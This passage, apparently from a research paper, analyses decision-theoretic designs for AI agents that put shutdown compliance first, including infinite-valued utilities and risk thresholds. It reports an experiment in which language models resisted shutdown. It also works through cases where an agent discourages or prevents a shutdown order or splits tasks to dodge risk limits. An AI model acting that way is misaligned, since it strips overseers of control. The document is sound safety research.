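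Designers may want other rules in the top layer too. Benavoli and colleagues suggest putting "do not kill" there alongside "comply with shutdown", with the developer's instructions below them and the user's lower still. Designers must then set an exchange rate between rules in the same layer and decide the order of the layers. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) address a related difficulty in public health, where authorities have invoked precaution to exclude men who have sex with men from giving blood. They generalise Bartha and colleagues' model to also account for ethical catastrophes, which may include the discrimination itself.

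Bartha and DesRoches defend their model partly on practical grounds. When the probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for ordinary calculation, a strict rule may be a good enough approximation. Stefánsson accepts that the rule may do better in practice, but he finds it hard to believe that value really has a lexicographic structure. His main objection is about the line between catastrophic outcomes and the rest.

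Suppose a government thinks that avoiding a lockdown would send at most x − 1 extra patients to intensive care, and that the economic gain is worth it. Then an unreliable expert predicts x patients, the number the government counts as catastrophic. If there is any chance that the expert is right, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown. One more patient makes only a small difference to society, but under the model it outweighs any sum of money. If the government makes the threshold vague instead, Stefánsson argues, the rule either permits choices that go round in a circle or leaves no permissible choice.

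Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, have no near misses. Ignoring a shutdown command looks like such a case if the agent is simply on or off, but the difficulty returns if the designer also cares how quickly it stops. If the limit is 60 seconds, no amount of work could justify the slightest added chance of taking 61 seconds.

Suppose the designer leaves the time limit for stopping vague, so that no single second turns a prompt stop into a late one, and the agent gets a little more work done each second. The agent then prefers stopping after one second to stopping at once, two seconds to one, and so on up to an hour. But an hour is clearly too late, so it also prefers stopping at once to stopping after an hour. For every option, there is another the agent prefers, so a rule that excludes any option with a preferred alternative would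 exclude them all.

The designer can avoid the threshold by setting the first entry to the negative of the number of seconds the agent takes to stop. The preferences are then consistent, but saving even one second has strict priority over the work. An agent carrying a heavy load would drop it rather than take one more second to set it down.

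## Hyperreal, surreal and relative utilities

At γ = ∞ the tasks tie because ∞ absorbs any finite amount added to it. Some larger number systems contain infinite numbers that don't. In these systems, a number ω (omega) is greater than every whole number but still follows the rules of ordinary arithmetic, so ω + 10 is greater than ω + 4, and ω/2 is less than ω. With γ = ω, the agent's options have these utilities:

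| | a = 0 (stays on) | a = 1 (shuts down) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a\* = 0 ("stay on") | ω, ω + 4, ω + 10 | 0, 4, 10 |
| a\* = 1 ("shut down") | 0, 4, 10 | ω, ω + 4, ω + 10 |

The agent obeys both commands and does the 10-task. It also chooses sensibly under risk, picking option A. That option has a one-in-a-billion risk of non-compliance and is worth 0.999999999ω + 10. Option B has a one-in-two risk and is worth 0.5ω, and ignoring the command is worth 10.

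Subtraction is also defined, since ω − ω = 0. A gamble with a 99% chance of an infinite reward and a 1% chance of an infinite penalty previously had no defined value. It is now worth 0.99ω − 0.01ω = 0.98ω. Obeying three commands is now worth 3ω, which is more than the ω for obeying one.

Some kinds of infinite number don't work this well. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) rule out the two kinds that Georg Cantor introduced. His cardinal numbers measure the sizes of sets, and adding a finite amount to an infinite cardinal leaves it unchanged, just as with ∞. His ordinal numbers measure positions in a sequence, and the order in which they are added matters, because ω + 10 is greater than ω but 10 + ω equals ω. An agent's usefulness would then depend on whether its designer wrote the shutdown term first or last.

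### The same ranking as the list

With ordinary probabilities, a weight of ω ranks options exactly as the two-entry list does. Take one option with probability of compliance p and task utility v, and another with q and w. As with a finite γ, the first is better by

(p − q)ω + (v − w).

If p is larger than q, the first term is infinite, so no finite difference in task utility can outweigh it. If p equals q, the task utilities determine the ranking. Each pair of options had a finite threshold above which γ gave this lexicographic ranking, and ω is above every one of these thresholds.

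Each additional layer of priority needs its own infinite number. For example, a designer who wants "do not kill" to rank above "comply with shutdown" can give the first a weight of ω² and the second a weight of ω.

The link between infinite numbers and lexicographic order is very general. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove that any complete and coherent preferences can be represented by a utility in some number system containing the real numbers. Coherence roughly means that no set of trades the person accepts adds up to a sure loss. The number system can consist of power series in an infinitesimal ε, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. These series are ordered lexicographically, so the first coefficient where two series differ determines which is larger. If ε is 1/ω, then 0.5ω + 10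 is the series 0.5ε⁻¹ + 10ε⁰, and its first coefficient, 0.5, is the probability of compliance.

A weight of ω outweighs only finite amounts of work. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount the future can run forever, and its designer values the total work at 10ω. A weight of ω is then too small, just as 12 was too small for two tasks worth 10 each. Chen and Rubio leave infinite sums of utilities to later work.

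### Herzberg's hyperreal numbers

The logician Abraham Robinson developed the hyperreal numbers in the 1960s. The usual construction represents each hyperreal by a sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … can represent ω and 10, 10, 10, … can represent 10, so 11, 12, 13, … represents ω + 10. One hyperreal is larger than another if its sequence is larger at almost all positions, and an ultrafilter determines which sets of positions count as "almost all". Two sequences that differ at only finitely many positions represent the same number.

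An agent with this ω as its weight therefore ranks two options the way agents with γ = 1, 2, 3, … rank them once γ is large enough. Using ω thus builds in the remedy of comparing utilities before taking the limit.

Herzberg uses the hyperreals to answer McClennen's objection that infinite utilities lack the support of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. He proves a hyperreal version of the theorem. It keeps completeness and transitivity, extends independence to hyperreal probabilities, and replaces continuity with a weaker axiom, infinitesimal continuity. The proof relies on the transfer principle, which carries a large class of statements about the real numbers over to the hyperreals. (The preferences must also meet a technical condition, which holds if ordinary functions and hyperreal constants are enough to define them.)

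Infinitesimal continuity still requires some gamble between the best and worst of three options to beat the middle one, but the chance of the worst may be infinitesimal. Suppose the agent has the 10-task and disobeys with probability r. This gamble has utility ω + 10 − rω. For any positive real r, that is worse than obeying with the 4-task for certain, which has utility ω + 4. At r = 5/ω, the gamble is better, with utility ω + 5.

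Mixed strategies no longer tie with wagering for God outright. If God exists with probability 0.1, wagering outright is worth 0.1ω plus a finite amount, while wagering only if a fair coin lands heads is worth 0.05ω plus a finite amount. Herzberg proves that a mixed strategy is infinitely worse than wagering outright whenever the chance of God's existence and the chance of not wagering are both more than infinitesimal.

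This approach doesn't meet Hájek's demand that adding to salvation should leave its value unchanged, because ω + 1 is greater than ω. Herzberg doubts that the demand fits Christian belief, since even a saved person would be better off if the people they love were saved too. But he also constructs a second set of utilities that meets it. This set contains the real numbers and an infinite utility qI for every probability q above 0. Adding a finite number to I leaves it unchanged, while ½I is less than I. The sum I + I is undefined, which blocks the argument that doubling the best possible thing must leave it unchanged.

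The second set brings back the original failure for a shutdown agent, because whatever the task, obeying is worth I and a one-half probability of obeying is worth ½I. Herzberg's theorem for this set assumes that the person is indifferent among all outcomes except salvation. Without that assumption, independence fails, because an even chance of I is worth ½I whether the alternative is worth 10 or 4. A designer can hardly accept the assumption, since it makes tasks worth 0, 4 and 10 equally good.

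### Chen and Rubio's surreal numbers

John Conway's surreal numbers include all the real numbers and all of Cantor's ordinals. Conway builds them in stages. The number {L | R} is the simplest number above everything in the set L and below everything in the set R. With both sets empty, the result is 0. The next stage gives {0 | } = 1 and { | 0} = −1, and a later one gives {0 | 1} = ½. Putting all the whole numbers on the left gives {0, 1, 2, … | } = ω. Adding ω on the right gives ω − 1, which is smaller than ω but still larger than every whole number. Unlike Cantor's addition, Conway's always gives the same sum in either order.

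Herzberg wrote in 2011 that he didn't see how to prove a von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities. Chen and Rubio prove one for decisions with finitely many possible states. Their axioms are the classical four, except that the probabilities in continuity and independence may be surreal. As in the classical proof, the best option gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other option is the probability λ at which the agent is indifferent between that option and a gamble that yields the best option with probability λ and the worst otherwise.

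In the running example, obeying with the 10-task is the best option and disobeying with the 0-task is the worst. The other options then include:

| Option | Utility on the original scale | Utility λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey with the 10-task | ω + 10 | 1 |
| Obey with the 4-task | ω + 4 | 1 − 6/(ω + 10) |
| Disobey with the 10-task | 10 | 10/(ω + 10) |
| Disobey with the 0-task | 0 | 0 |

No utility on this scale is infinite, but the differences between tasks are infinitesimal. The obedient options therefore still have different utilities, whereas dividing by a finite γ that grew without limit made these options tie at 1.

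Chen and Rubio answer the coin toss as Herzberg does, since pω is less than ω for every probability p below 1. They think the Wager fails instead because other gods might exist. In their example, Zeus rewards his own followers with ω and gives everyone else −ω, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and gives everyone else −ω. If Zeus has a probability of 0.5, Athena 0.3 and Apollo 0.1, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω plus 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω plus 10. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, atheism is best, at 0.3ω plus 50. The best choice therefore depends on the evidence, which the Wager was supposed to make irrelevant.

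Hyperreal utilities let an agent weigh one infinite penalty against another, and a designer has no reason to regret this. Suppose "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" both carry an infinite penalty of ω, and stopping now has a 30% chance of killing someone. Stopping has an expected penalty of 0.3ω, and carrying on has a penalty of ω if it is otherwise safe, so the agent stops. With ∞ in place of ω, both options would be worth −∞, and the agent could not rank them by expected utility.

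Chen and Rubio reject Hájek's demand because they doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple. Hájek also complains that ω² exceeds ω as vastly as ω exceeds 1, so salvation looks trivial beside some larger reward. Chen and Rubio reply that a larger number on the scale doesn't show that a better outcome is conceivable. Assigning 1 to an apple and ω to salvation represents the same preferences as assigning ω to the apple and ω² to salvation.

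### Bartha's ratios

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, keeps ordinary ∞ but uses it only for comparisons between outcomes. He measures the utility of A relative to B from a base-point Z, an outcome no better than either of them. With finite utilities, this is the ratio

U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

At γ = 12, obeying with the 4-task is worth 16, obeying with the 10-task is worth 22, and disobeying with the 0-task is worth 0. If disobeying with the 0-task is the baseline, the utility of obeying with the 4-task relative to obeying with the 10-task is 16/22, or about 0.73.

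When continuity fails, Bartha defines the ratio through preferences. A has infinite utility relative to B if the agent would give up B for a gamble between A and Z, however small the chance of A. He proves that if preferences satisfy the usual axioms apart from continuity, exactly one function assigns relative utilities with the right properties. Its values are non-negative real numbers or ∞, and the relative utility of a gamble is the average of the relative utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent then maximises expected utility relative to the best outcome, rather than ordinary expected utility.

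If God exists with probability q, wagering outright scores q relative to salvation and tossing a coin first scores ½q. All earthly outcomes score 0. In the shutdown case, A scores 0.999999999, B scores 0.5 and ignoring the command scores 0. But the tasks tie again when the agent is certain to obey, because from the base-point of disobedience they all look equally far away. Bartha breaks ties like this by striking out the dominated options and moving the base-point up to the worst remaining outcome:

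| Option | Measured from disobeying with the 0-task | Measured from obeying with the 0-task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey with the 10-task | 1 | 1 |
| Obey with the 4-task | 1 | 0.4 |
| Obey with the 0-task | 1 | 0 |
| Disobey with the 10-task | 0 | struck out |

The second column restores the agent's preference for the 10-task, but under uncertainty the procedure can get stuck. Suppose the off switch has an even chance of being broken. One option yields 10 units of work if the switch works and none if it is broken, and another yields 4 either way. As lists they are worth (0.5, 5) and (0.5, 4), so the first is better. Relative to the best outcome, both score 0.5. Neither dominates the other, and the base-point can't move up because both may end in disobedience. The procedure therefore fails to identify the agent's preference for the first option.

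Bartha's method comes closest to satisfying Hájek. Salvation has a utility of ∞ relative to any earthly reward, and ∞ + 1 is still ∞. The method doesn't assign salvation a number of units, so salvation can be the best possible outcome without an arbitrary ceiling. However, a single ratio may hide differences the designer cares about. Obeying with the 4-task and obeying with the 10-task are both infinitely better than disobeying with the 10-task, and the agent has to change the base-point or the outcome it divides by to distinguish them.

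### Infinitesimal risks

An agent with weight ω and an agent with the two-entry list can choose differently once probabilities can be infinitesimal. An agent with γ = ω accepts an added risk r of non-compliance whenever the gain in task utility exceeds rω, by the same rule as an agent with a finite weight. A risk of 5/ω lowers its expected utility by 5, which is less than the 6 it gains by doing the 10-task instead of the 4-task, so it takes the risk. An agent with the two-entry list would refuse, because 1 − 5/ω is less than 1.

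Which infinite number the designer chose now matters as well:

| γ | Cost of a risk of 5/ω | Does the agent take the risk for 6 more units of work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √ω | 5/√ω, an infinitesimal amount | Yes |
| ω | 5 | Yes |
| 2ω | 10 | No |
| ω² | 5ω | No |

With ordinary probabilities, all four weights give the same choices. Raising the weight doesn't permanently restore strict priority, because an agent with weight γ always accepts some risk smaller than 6/γ for this gain.

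Chen and Rubio acknowledge this limit in a footnote about Theresa, who values salvation infinitely more than money. She thinks Odin is the true god with probability 0.6 and Ra with probability 0.4. No sum of money could persuade her to switch to Ra, though a large enough sum would if she placed only a finite value on salvation. But if the two probabilities differed only infinitesimally, a finite bribe could work, and the surreal theory can't represent someone who would still refuse it.

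Infinitesimal probabilities can also reverse choices between infinite rewards. In a variant of the Zeus and Apollo example, Apollo's reward for atheism is infinitely larger than Zeus's reward for following him, so atheism is best as long as Apollo has an ordinary positive probability. If Apollo's probability is instead infinitesimal, equal to one divided by his reward, the reward adds only 1 to the value of atheism, and following Zeus becomes best.

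A designer might welcome infinitesimal probabilities because an agent could then treat a far-fetched failure of the off switch as possible without giving up much work to avoid it. But it's unclear how the agent would arrive at such a probability. Chen and Rubio imagine Blaise, who holds a ticket to salvation that he wouldn't sell at any price. After seeing a great deal of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it for a finite sum but not give it away, so his probability that it is genuine must have become infinitesimal. Ordinary evidence can't cause this change, because if Blaise starts with an ordinary positive probability and each piece of evidence is only finitely strong, Bayes' rule always leaves him with another ordinary positive probability.

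Chen and Rubio's other example, a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, is more convincing, though decisions about shutdown rarely involve such lotteries. If each ticket had the same ordinary positive probability of winning, the probabilities would add up to infinity. Giving each ticket an infinitesimal probability avoids this.

*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) proves that infinitesimal probabilities have a lexicographic order, so an agent that used them could still rank them in layers. In a simple case, the agent compares the ordinary parts first and, if those are equal, compares the multiples of 1/ω.

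### Which infinite number, and how to find out

Hájek objects that choosing one infinite number for salvation over another is arbitrary. Herzberg replies that all von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are arbitrary in this way, because multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences they represent. Choosing ω over another infinite number is then a choice of scale, like choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit.

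Herzberg's reply is right if the designer rescales everything. Doubling all the utilities gives tasks worth 0, 8 and 20 and a weight of 2ω, and the agent behaves as before. But replacing ω with 2ω while the tasks stay at 0, 4 and 10 doubles the importance of obedience relative to work. This makes no difference with ordinary probabilities, but with infinitesimal ones it determines whether the agent takes the risk of 5/ω. The reply works for a person whose preferences about infinitesimal gambles already fix the ratio, but the designer of an agent has to pick the ratio.

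Bartha also asks what surreal utilities mean. Ordinary utilities get their meaning from choices between gambles. Chen and Rubio's theorem gives surreal utilities meaning in the same way, but the gambles need surreal probabilities. Measuring the value of obeying with the 4-task would require a gamble with a chance of failure of exactly 6/(ω + 10), which no coin or die can produce.

Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, starts from choices between acts instead of lotteries with given probabilities. Leonard Savage had derived both probabilities and utilities from such choices. Savage's sixth axiom requires that the possible states can be divided into events so unlikely that changing the result in any one of them, even to something terrible, doesn't reverse a strict preference. Molnar weakens this axiom to allow infinite and infinitesimal values. His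 theorem shows what a person would have to accept to reason with these values, but not that anyone's choices reveal them.

Bartha's definition of infinite relative utility uses only ordinary probabilities, but it must hold for all of them, however small, so no finite set of choices can confirm it. For example, if someone refuses a one-in-a-million risk of non-compliance for a gain of 10, a weight of 10 million explains the refusal as well as ω does. A system that learns from recorded choices therefore can't discover that obedience has infinite weight.

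The usual learning methods wouldn't produce such a weight. Benavoli and colleagues represent the learned task utility with continuous functions such as neural networks, whose outputs are ordinary numbers. The designer would have to add the ω term by hand, as with a finite γ. A program could most simply store pω + v as the lexicographic list, with p and v as separate numbers and an instruction to compare p first.

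## Small risks under a strict priority for shutdown

An agent with a lexicographic utility considers the value of its tasks only when its options have exactly the same probability of compliance. Suppose it can do the 10-task with a compliance probability of 0.999999, or sit idle with a probability of 0.9999991. It sits idle, because (0.9999991, 0) ranks above (0.999999, 10). The difference in probability is one in ten million, and the agent would still sit idle if the task were worth 10 billion.

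Exact ties are rare when results are uncertain. Tasks put different loads on the hardware and take different amounts of time, and either can change the chance that a shutdown succeeds. If the agent estimates that chance at 0.9999990 for the 10-task, 0.9999993 for the 4-task and 0.9999991 for the 0-task, it does the 4-task. If these differences are unrelated to the tasks' value, the agent's work is worth 4.67 on average, the same as when an agent with γ = ∞ picks at random. The average is probably lower in practice, because a machine that does less has fewer ways to go wrong.

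The agent could also spend its time testing the off switch. If each successful test halves the chance of an undetected fault, another test always raises the first entry, so the agent prefers to keep testing and may never start work. Unlike the agent with γ = ∞, this one can distinguish between its tasks, but that ability almost never affects what it does.

### Irrelevance, absurd demands or a forbidden pair

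Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that small risks cause trouble for every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He builds on *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, and describes their example of a skier who is endangering several people's lives. Someone could save them by killing the skier, but doesn't know whether the skier is creating the danger on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill a person who poses a threat by accident, the problem is how sure the rescuer has to be that the skier is acting on purpose.

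Huemer prefers the example of a criminal trial, because more absolutists agree that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. He considers three views about how much risk of breaking such a rule is acceptable:

- Zero risk tolerance: the rule applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it. No court could then convict anyone, so the rule makes absurd demands.
- Maximal risk tolerance: the rule applies only when it is certain that an act would break it. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule becomes irrelevant.
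- A risk threshold: the rule applies when the chance of breaking it is above some probability t. Two acts can then each be permissible although doing both is not.

The plain lexicographic agent has zero risk tolerance. An agent with maximal risk tolerance could ignore a shutdown order in exchange for enough work, as long as there was some chance that someone would cut the power anyway.

To see the trouble with a threshold, let t be 1%. The agent can do either or both of two 10-tasks, and each adds an independent 0.8% risk that it will ignore an order. Each task is permissible on its own. If the agent does both, the chance of ignoring at least one order is

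1 − 0.992² = 0.0159, or about 1.6%,

so the rule forbids doing both, however valuable the work.

This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. In one of his examples, a bomb expert can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. The principle doesn't apply there, because cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. The two tasks aren't connected in this way, because neither changes the risk of the other.

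A threshold causes the opposite problem when a rule requires someone to do something. Huemer imagines a donor who puts the creation of great art above any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance of producing a masterpiece slightly below the threshold t. The two gifts are justified together but not separately. Similarly, suppose the agent can run two tests of its off switch, each with a 0.8% chance of finding a fault. At t = 1%, each test alone matters less than the work it would delay, but the two together matter more than any amount of work.

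### Adding the risks together

One reply is to apply the threshold to sequences of acts. The agent may then do either 10-task, but not both. Huemer objects that this is far too strict for a policy that covers many cases. Suppose t is 1%, and courts convict a million people who each have a 0.001% chance of being innocent. The chance that at least one is innocent is 99.995%, so the rule would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Similarly, an agent that has a 0.001% chance of ignoring each of a million orders has a 99.995% chance of ignoring at least one.

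It is also unclear whose risks to add together. Huemer points out that a jury might need only a 95% probability of guilt to convict, while a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99%. The same question applies to software, because an operator can run many copies of one agent. If each copy has its own risk allowance, the total risk grows with the number of copies. If they share one allowance, one copy that takes too much risk can use it up and leave the others idle.

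Another version applies the threshold to each person at risk, so no act may expose anyone to a probability greater than t of having their rights violated. Huemer tests this by setting t at 10% and imagining a soldier who can end a war in several ways. The soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

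A threshold for each shutdown order has the same flaw. At t = 1%, it forbids the agent from taking a 1.1% risk of ignoring one particular order. But it allows the agent to disobey with certainty by ignoring one of 200 orders chosen at random, because each order has only a 0.5% chance of being ignored.

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up strict priority and multiply the weight of a reason by its probability, as an agent with a finite γ does.

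### Ignoring improbable results

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) keeps the lexicographic list but changes the probabilities in it. For each option, the agent leaves out any result that is much less probable than the most probable one, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and then compares the lists as before. If the cut-off is at odds of 1 to 99, the agent ignores a one-in-a-million risk of non-compliance. The 10-task and idling then both have a compliance probability of 1, so the agent does the 10-task.

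In Lee-Stronach's example, a public official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She puts pedestrians' safety above any amount of passenger satisfaction. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless and 1000 units of safety will be lost. If she keeps it, pedestrians are more complacent, and there is a 45% chance of losing 2 units. The expected loss is 1 unit if she raises the limit and 0.9 if she keeps it, so under the plain lexicographic rule she keeps it. With the cut-off, she ignores the 0.1% chance. Raising the limit then has an expected loss of 0, so she raises it for the sake of safety.

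Lee-Stronach argues that the right cut-off depends on the situation and is whichever one gives the best expected results when the official follows it as a rule, with safety still coming first. People have limited time and weigh evidence imperfectly, so they may protect safety better if they ignore some remote possibilities. But the official in this example has already done the calculation, and ignoring the 0.1% chance increases the expected loss of safety.

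He concedes in a later chapter that more capable agents might handle very small probabilities, which would bring the problem back. This is a serious weakness if the agent is a machine. When it takes almost no effort to account for a one-in-a-million risk, the cut-off that best protects obedience is close to zero, and the agent goes back to idling. A designer can impose a higher cut-off so that the agent gets some work done, but this sacrifices some obedience.

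The cut-off is also hard to apply to repeated risks. Take the earlier case of 100 orders with an independent 0.9% risk of ignoring each one, which adds up to a 60% chance of ignoring at least one. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, the risk that it takes into account depends on how it lists the possible results:

| How the agent lists the results | Chance of failure it takes into account |
| --- | --- |
| Separately for each order: "obeyed" or "ignored" | 0 |
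| For all the orders: "all obeyed" or "at least one ignored" | 60% |
| Every possible sequence of obeyed and ignored orders | 0 |

In the last row, the most probable sequence is the one in which the agent obeys every order, at about 40%. Any particular sequence with one failure has a probability of about 0.37%, which is 110 times smaller, and sequences with more failures are even less probable. The agent therefore leaves out every sequence with a failure, although together these sequences are more likely than perfect obedience.

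Lee-Stronach replies that lexical priority doesn't cause the conflict in cases like this, and that a theory must first specify which risks matter. The official might care about the risk to particular groups, such as children at weekends, or about the risk that anyone dies. He is right that specifying this removes the contradiction. The designer of a shutdown agent presumably cares whether any order fails, the case in the middle row. But the agent must then keep its risk over all 100 orders to about 1%, or 0.01% per order. For a million orders, the limit is one in 100 million per order, so the requirement becomes absurd again as the number of orders grows.

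In a separate chapter, he discusses choices made over time, using a finite model in which the total value of a lesser good has a ceiling. Each additional headache cured adds less value, and the total never reaches the value of saving a life. If the count starts again with each choice, a donor who pays for headache cures in instalments appears to do more good than one who pays the same sum at once. Lee-Stronach sketches a solution in which the count continues for as long as the same people's claims compete. An agent that restarts its count of risks with each task can exploit the same loophole by splitting a task with a 1.6% risk into two parts with a 0.8% risk each.

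### Ignoring abnormal results

Smith also lets people ignore some risks. He gives the example of someone who drives to a pharmacy because a friend has a headache. If preserving life has strict priority over relieving headaches, even a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash would rule out the trip. But he argues that probability alone can't determine which risks are negligible.

Suppose a pile contains 10 million pills, of which one is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If people may ignore risks below one in 5 million, someone may give a friend a pill. With ten poisoned pills, the chance of poisoning the friend is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has only a one-in-ten-million chance, so all ten can be ignored. If each painkiller also counts separately, every outcome is ignored and the expected utility is undefined.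 Comparing each outcome with the most probable one, as Lee-Stronach does, prevents this, but whether a risk may be ignored still depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes.

Smith proposes to ignore abnormal results, meaning those that would need a lot of explanation. If a sober driver in a working car has a fatal crash on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as a sudden loss of consciousness. But picking a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, however large the pile. Each result gets a rank: 0 if it is normal, and a higher whole number the more explanation it needs. The agent drops results above a chosen rank, rescales the probabilities of the others and compares the lists as before.

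If the off switch fails only when both a part and its backup break, the agent may be able to ignore that failure and do the 10-task. But suppose a network sends the shutdown signal along one of a billion routes at random, and one route is dead. A failure would then need no special explanation, just as picking the one poisoned pill among a billion would need none. Smith says even one such pill is too many. The agent would have to give up any amount of work to avoid this one-in-a-billion risk of a failed shutdown. Real engineering risks can be hard to classify. When a memory chip with a known error rate makes an error, an engineer might treat it as normal or look for its cause.

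Repeated risks never add up under this rule, because the rank of "either X or Y" is the lower of the ranks of X and Y. If ignoring one order is abnormal enough for the agent to disregard, so is ignoring at least one of a million. Two negligible risks therefore never combine into a forbidden pair, which avoids the problem with Huemer's threshold. But at a risk of 0.001% per order, the agent has a 99.995% chance of ignoring at least one of the million orders, and the rule lets it treat that chance as zero, even though perfect obedience now seems to be the outcome that needs explaining.

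Smith acknowledges that his rule can classify a highly probable result as negligible, and he finds this troubling. He suggests that one could set a stricter limit when the stakes are high. He also stresses that his rule permits people to ignore such risks but doesn't require them to. This may be enough for a person, who can judge when to use the permission, but a program needs another rule for deciding when to use it.

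### Filtering out risky acts

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological Decision Theory*, argues that ignoring improbable results leads to bad decisions. He imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who must never kill civilians and each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101. Each of her two buildings has a 0.2% chance of being hit. If the commanders ignore probabilities below 0.3%, Doris may test her missile but Boris may not.

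Once an agent ignores a risk, the size of that risk no longer affects its choices. Suppose a shutdown agent ignores any risk of non-compliance below 1%. It won't give up even a second of work to lower a 0.9% risk to one in a million, and it has no reason to tell anyone that the off switch needs repair. Barrington adds that such an agent won't accept any bet that pays only if the ignored possibility occurs, because it treats the chance as zero.

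His alternative, called filtered maximization, takes every result into account. The agent gives each outcome a "duty value" and rules out acts whose expected duty value is too low. It then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value.

For a shutdown agent, the duty value could be −1 for each ignored order, and the filter could rule out anything below −0.01:

| Option | Expected duty value | Work | Result |
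| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-task, one-in-a-million risk | −0.000001 | 10 | Passes, and the agent chooses it |
| Idling, with a slightly smaller risk | −0.0000009 | 0 | Passes |
| A task with a 5% risk | −0.05 | 1,000 | Ruled out |

The agent does useful work, but no amount of work makes up for a large risk. Splitting a result into parts doesn't change an average, so Boris and Doris also get the same verdict. If each death counts as −1, both tests have an expected duty value of −0.4.

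Repeated risks are still a problem. If each of two tasks has a 0.8% risk, each has an expected duty value of −0.008 and passes the filter. Together they score −0.016, so an agent that applies the filter to the pair must reject it. An agent that applies the filter only to single acts can take a 0.9% risk on each of 100 orders, with the same 60% chance of at least one failure as before.

The designer can instead apply the filter to the agent's whole plan, which gives the agent a fixed budget of risk. Over 100 orders, a budget of 0.01 expected failures allows an average risk of 0.01% per order. To get the most work out of the budget, the agent should take the risks that yield the most work per unit of risk, much as an agent with a finite γ would, but it must stop when the budget runs out. An agent that runs indefinitely and can't bring its risks down towards zero will eventually use up any budget.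 The designer then has to decide what the agent should do when no option passes the filter.

### Is shutdown clearer than "do not kill"?

In response to worries about strict rules under uncertainty, Benavoli and colleagues say that shutdown is a clearer instruction than "do not kill". They have a point, because it is much easier to tell whether a machine is off than whether a death counts as a forbidden killing, which can depend on the killer's intentions and on whether the victim was innocent.

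But a clear order can still fail, because the signal may not arrive or one of the agent's programs may keep running, and the chance of this can vary by task. The wording and placement of an order can matter too. In the experiment in which language models expected a shutdown before their next task, Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that normally take precedence over the user's. Benavoli and colleagues, describing their own proposal, say that system prompts might have strict priority over user prompts. The experiment suggests that putting an instruction in the system prompt isn't enough to give it that priority.

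A better way to support their reply is to make the chance of shutdown independent of the task. Suppose engineers install a power cut-off that works with probability 0.999 whatever the agent does, unless the agent openly blocks it. Every task then has a first entry of 0.999, so the agent does the 10-task, while blocking the cut-off still ranks last. This holds only while the agent regards the probabilities as exactly equal. If it learns that heavier work warms the circuit and makes the cut-off one part in a billion more likely to fail, the agent stops working.

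### Influencing the command

The model of Benavoli and colleagues treats the command a\* as fixed. If the agent can influence the command, strict priority can give it a strong reason to do so.

Suppose the agent complies with a probability of 0.999 when the human tells it to stay on, and 0.990 when the human tells it to shut down. A shutdown may be harder to carry out because it requires several programs to stop at once. If the chance of a shutdown order is π, the overall probability of compliance is

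0.999 × (1 − π) + 0.990 × π = 0.999 − 0.009π.

This rises as π falls, so the agent scores best if the order never comes. Let the chance of an order be 50% if the agent leaves the human alone. It can lower the chance to 10%, but this leaves time only for the 4-task, or it can spend all its time making sure that no order comes. Counting work only when the human says "stay on", and leaving out the rare failures, the options are:

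| The agent's choice | Chance of a shutdown order | List |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the human alone and do the 10-task | 50% | (0.9945, 5) |
| Discourage the order and do the 4-task | 10% | (0.9981, 3.6) |
| Prevent the order and do no work | 0 | (0.9990, 0) |

The lexicographic agent prevents the order, although doing so means giving up all its work. An agent with γ = 12 would leave the human alone, because that is worth about 16.9, compared with about 15.6 for discouraging the order and 12.0 for preventing it. In this example, a larger weight on obedience makes the agent interfere more. It would discourage the order if γ were above about 390 and prevent it if γ were above 4000.

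An agent that can comply perfectly with either command prefers "stay on" only because it can then work, so even a tiny risk to compliance would deter it from interfering. In the new example, interfering improves compliance itself, so no amount of lost work can deter the agent.

A machine that must run for months may crash, which counts as failing to obey "stay on". If the two probabilities are swapped, the agent instead does best by getting the human to order a shutdown. Thornley's second requirement rules out both kinds of interference, but here the agent is neutral only if the two probabilities are exactly equal.

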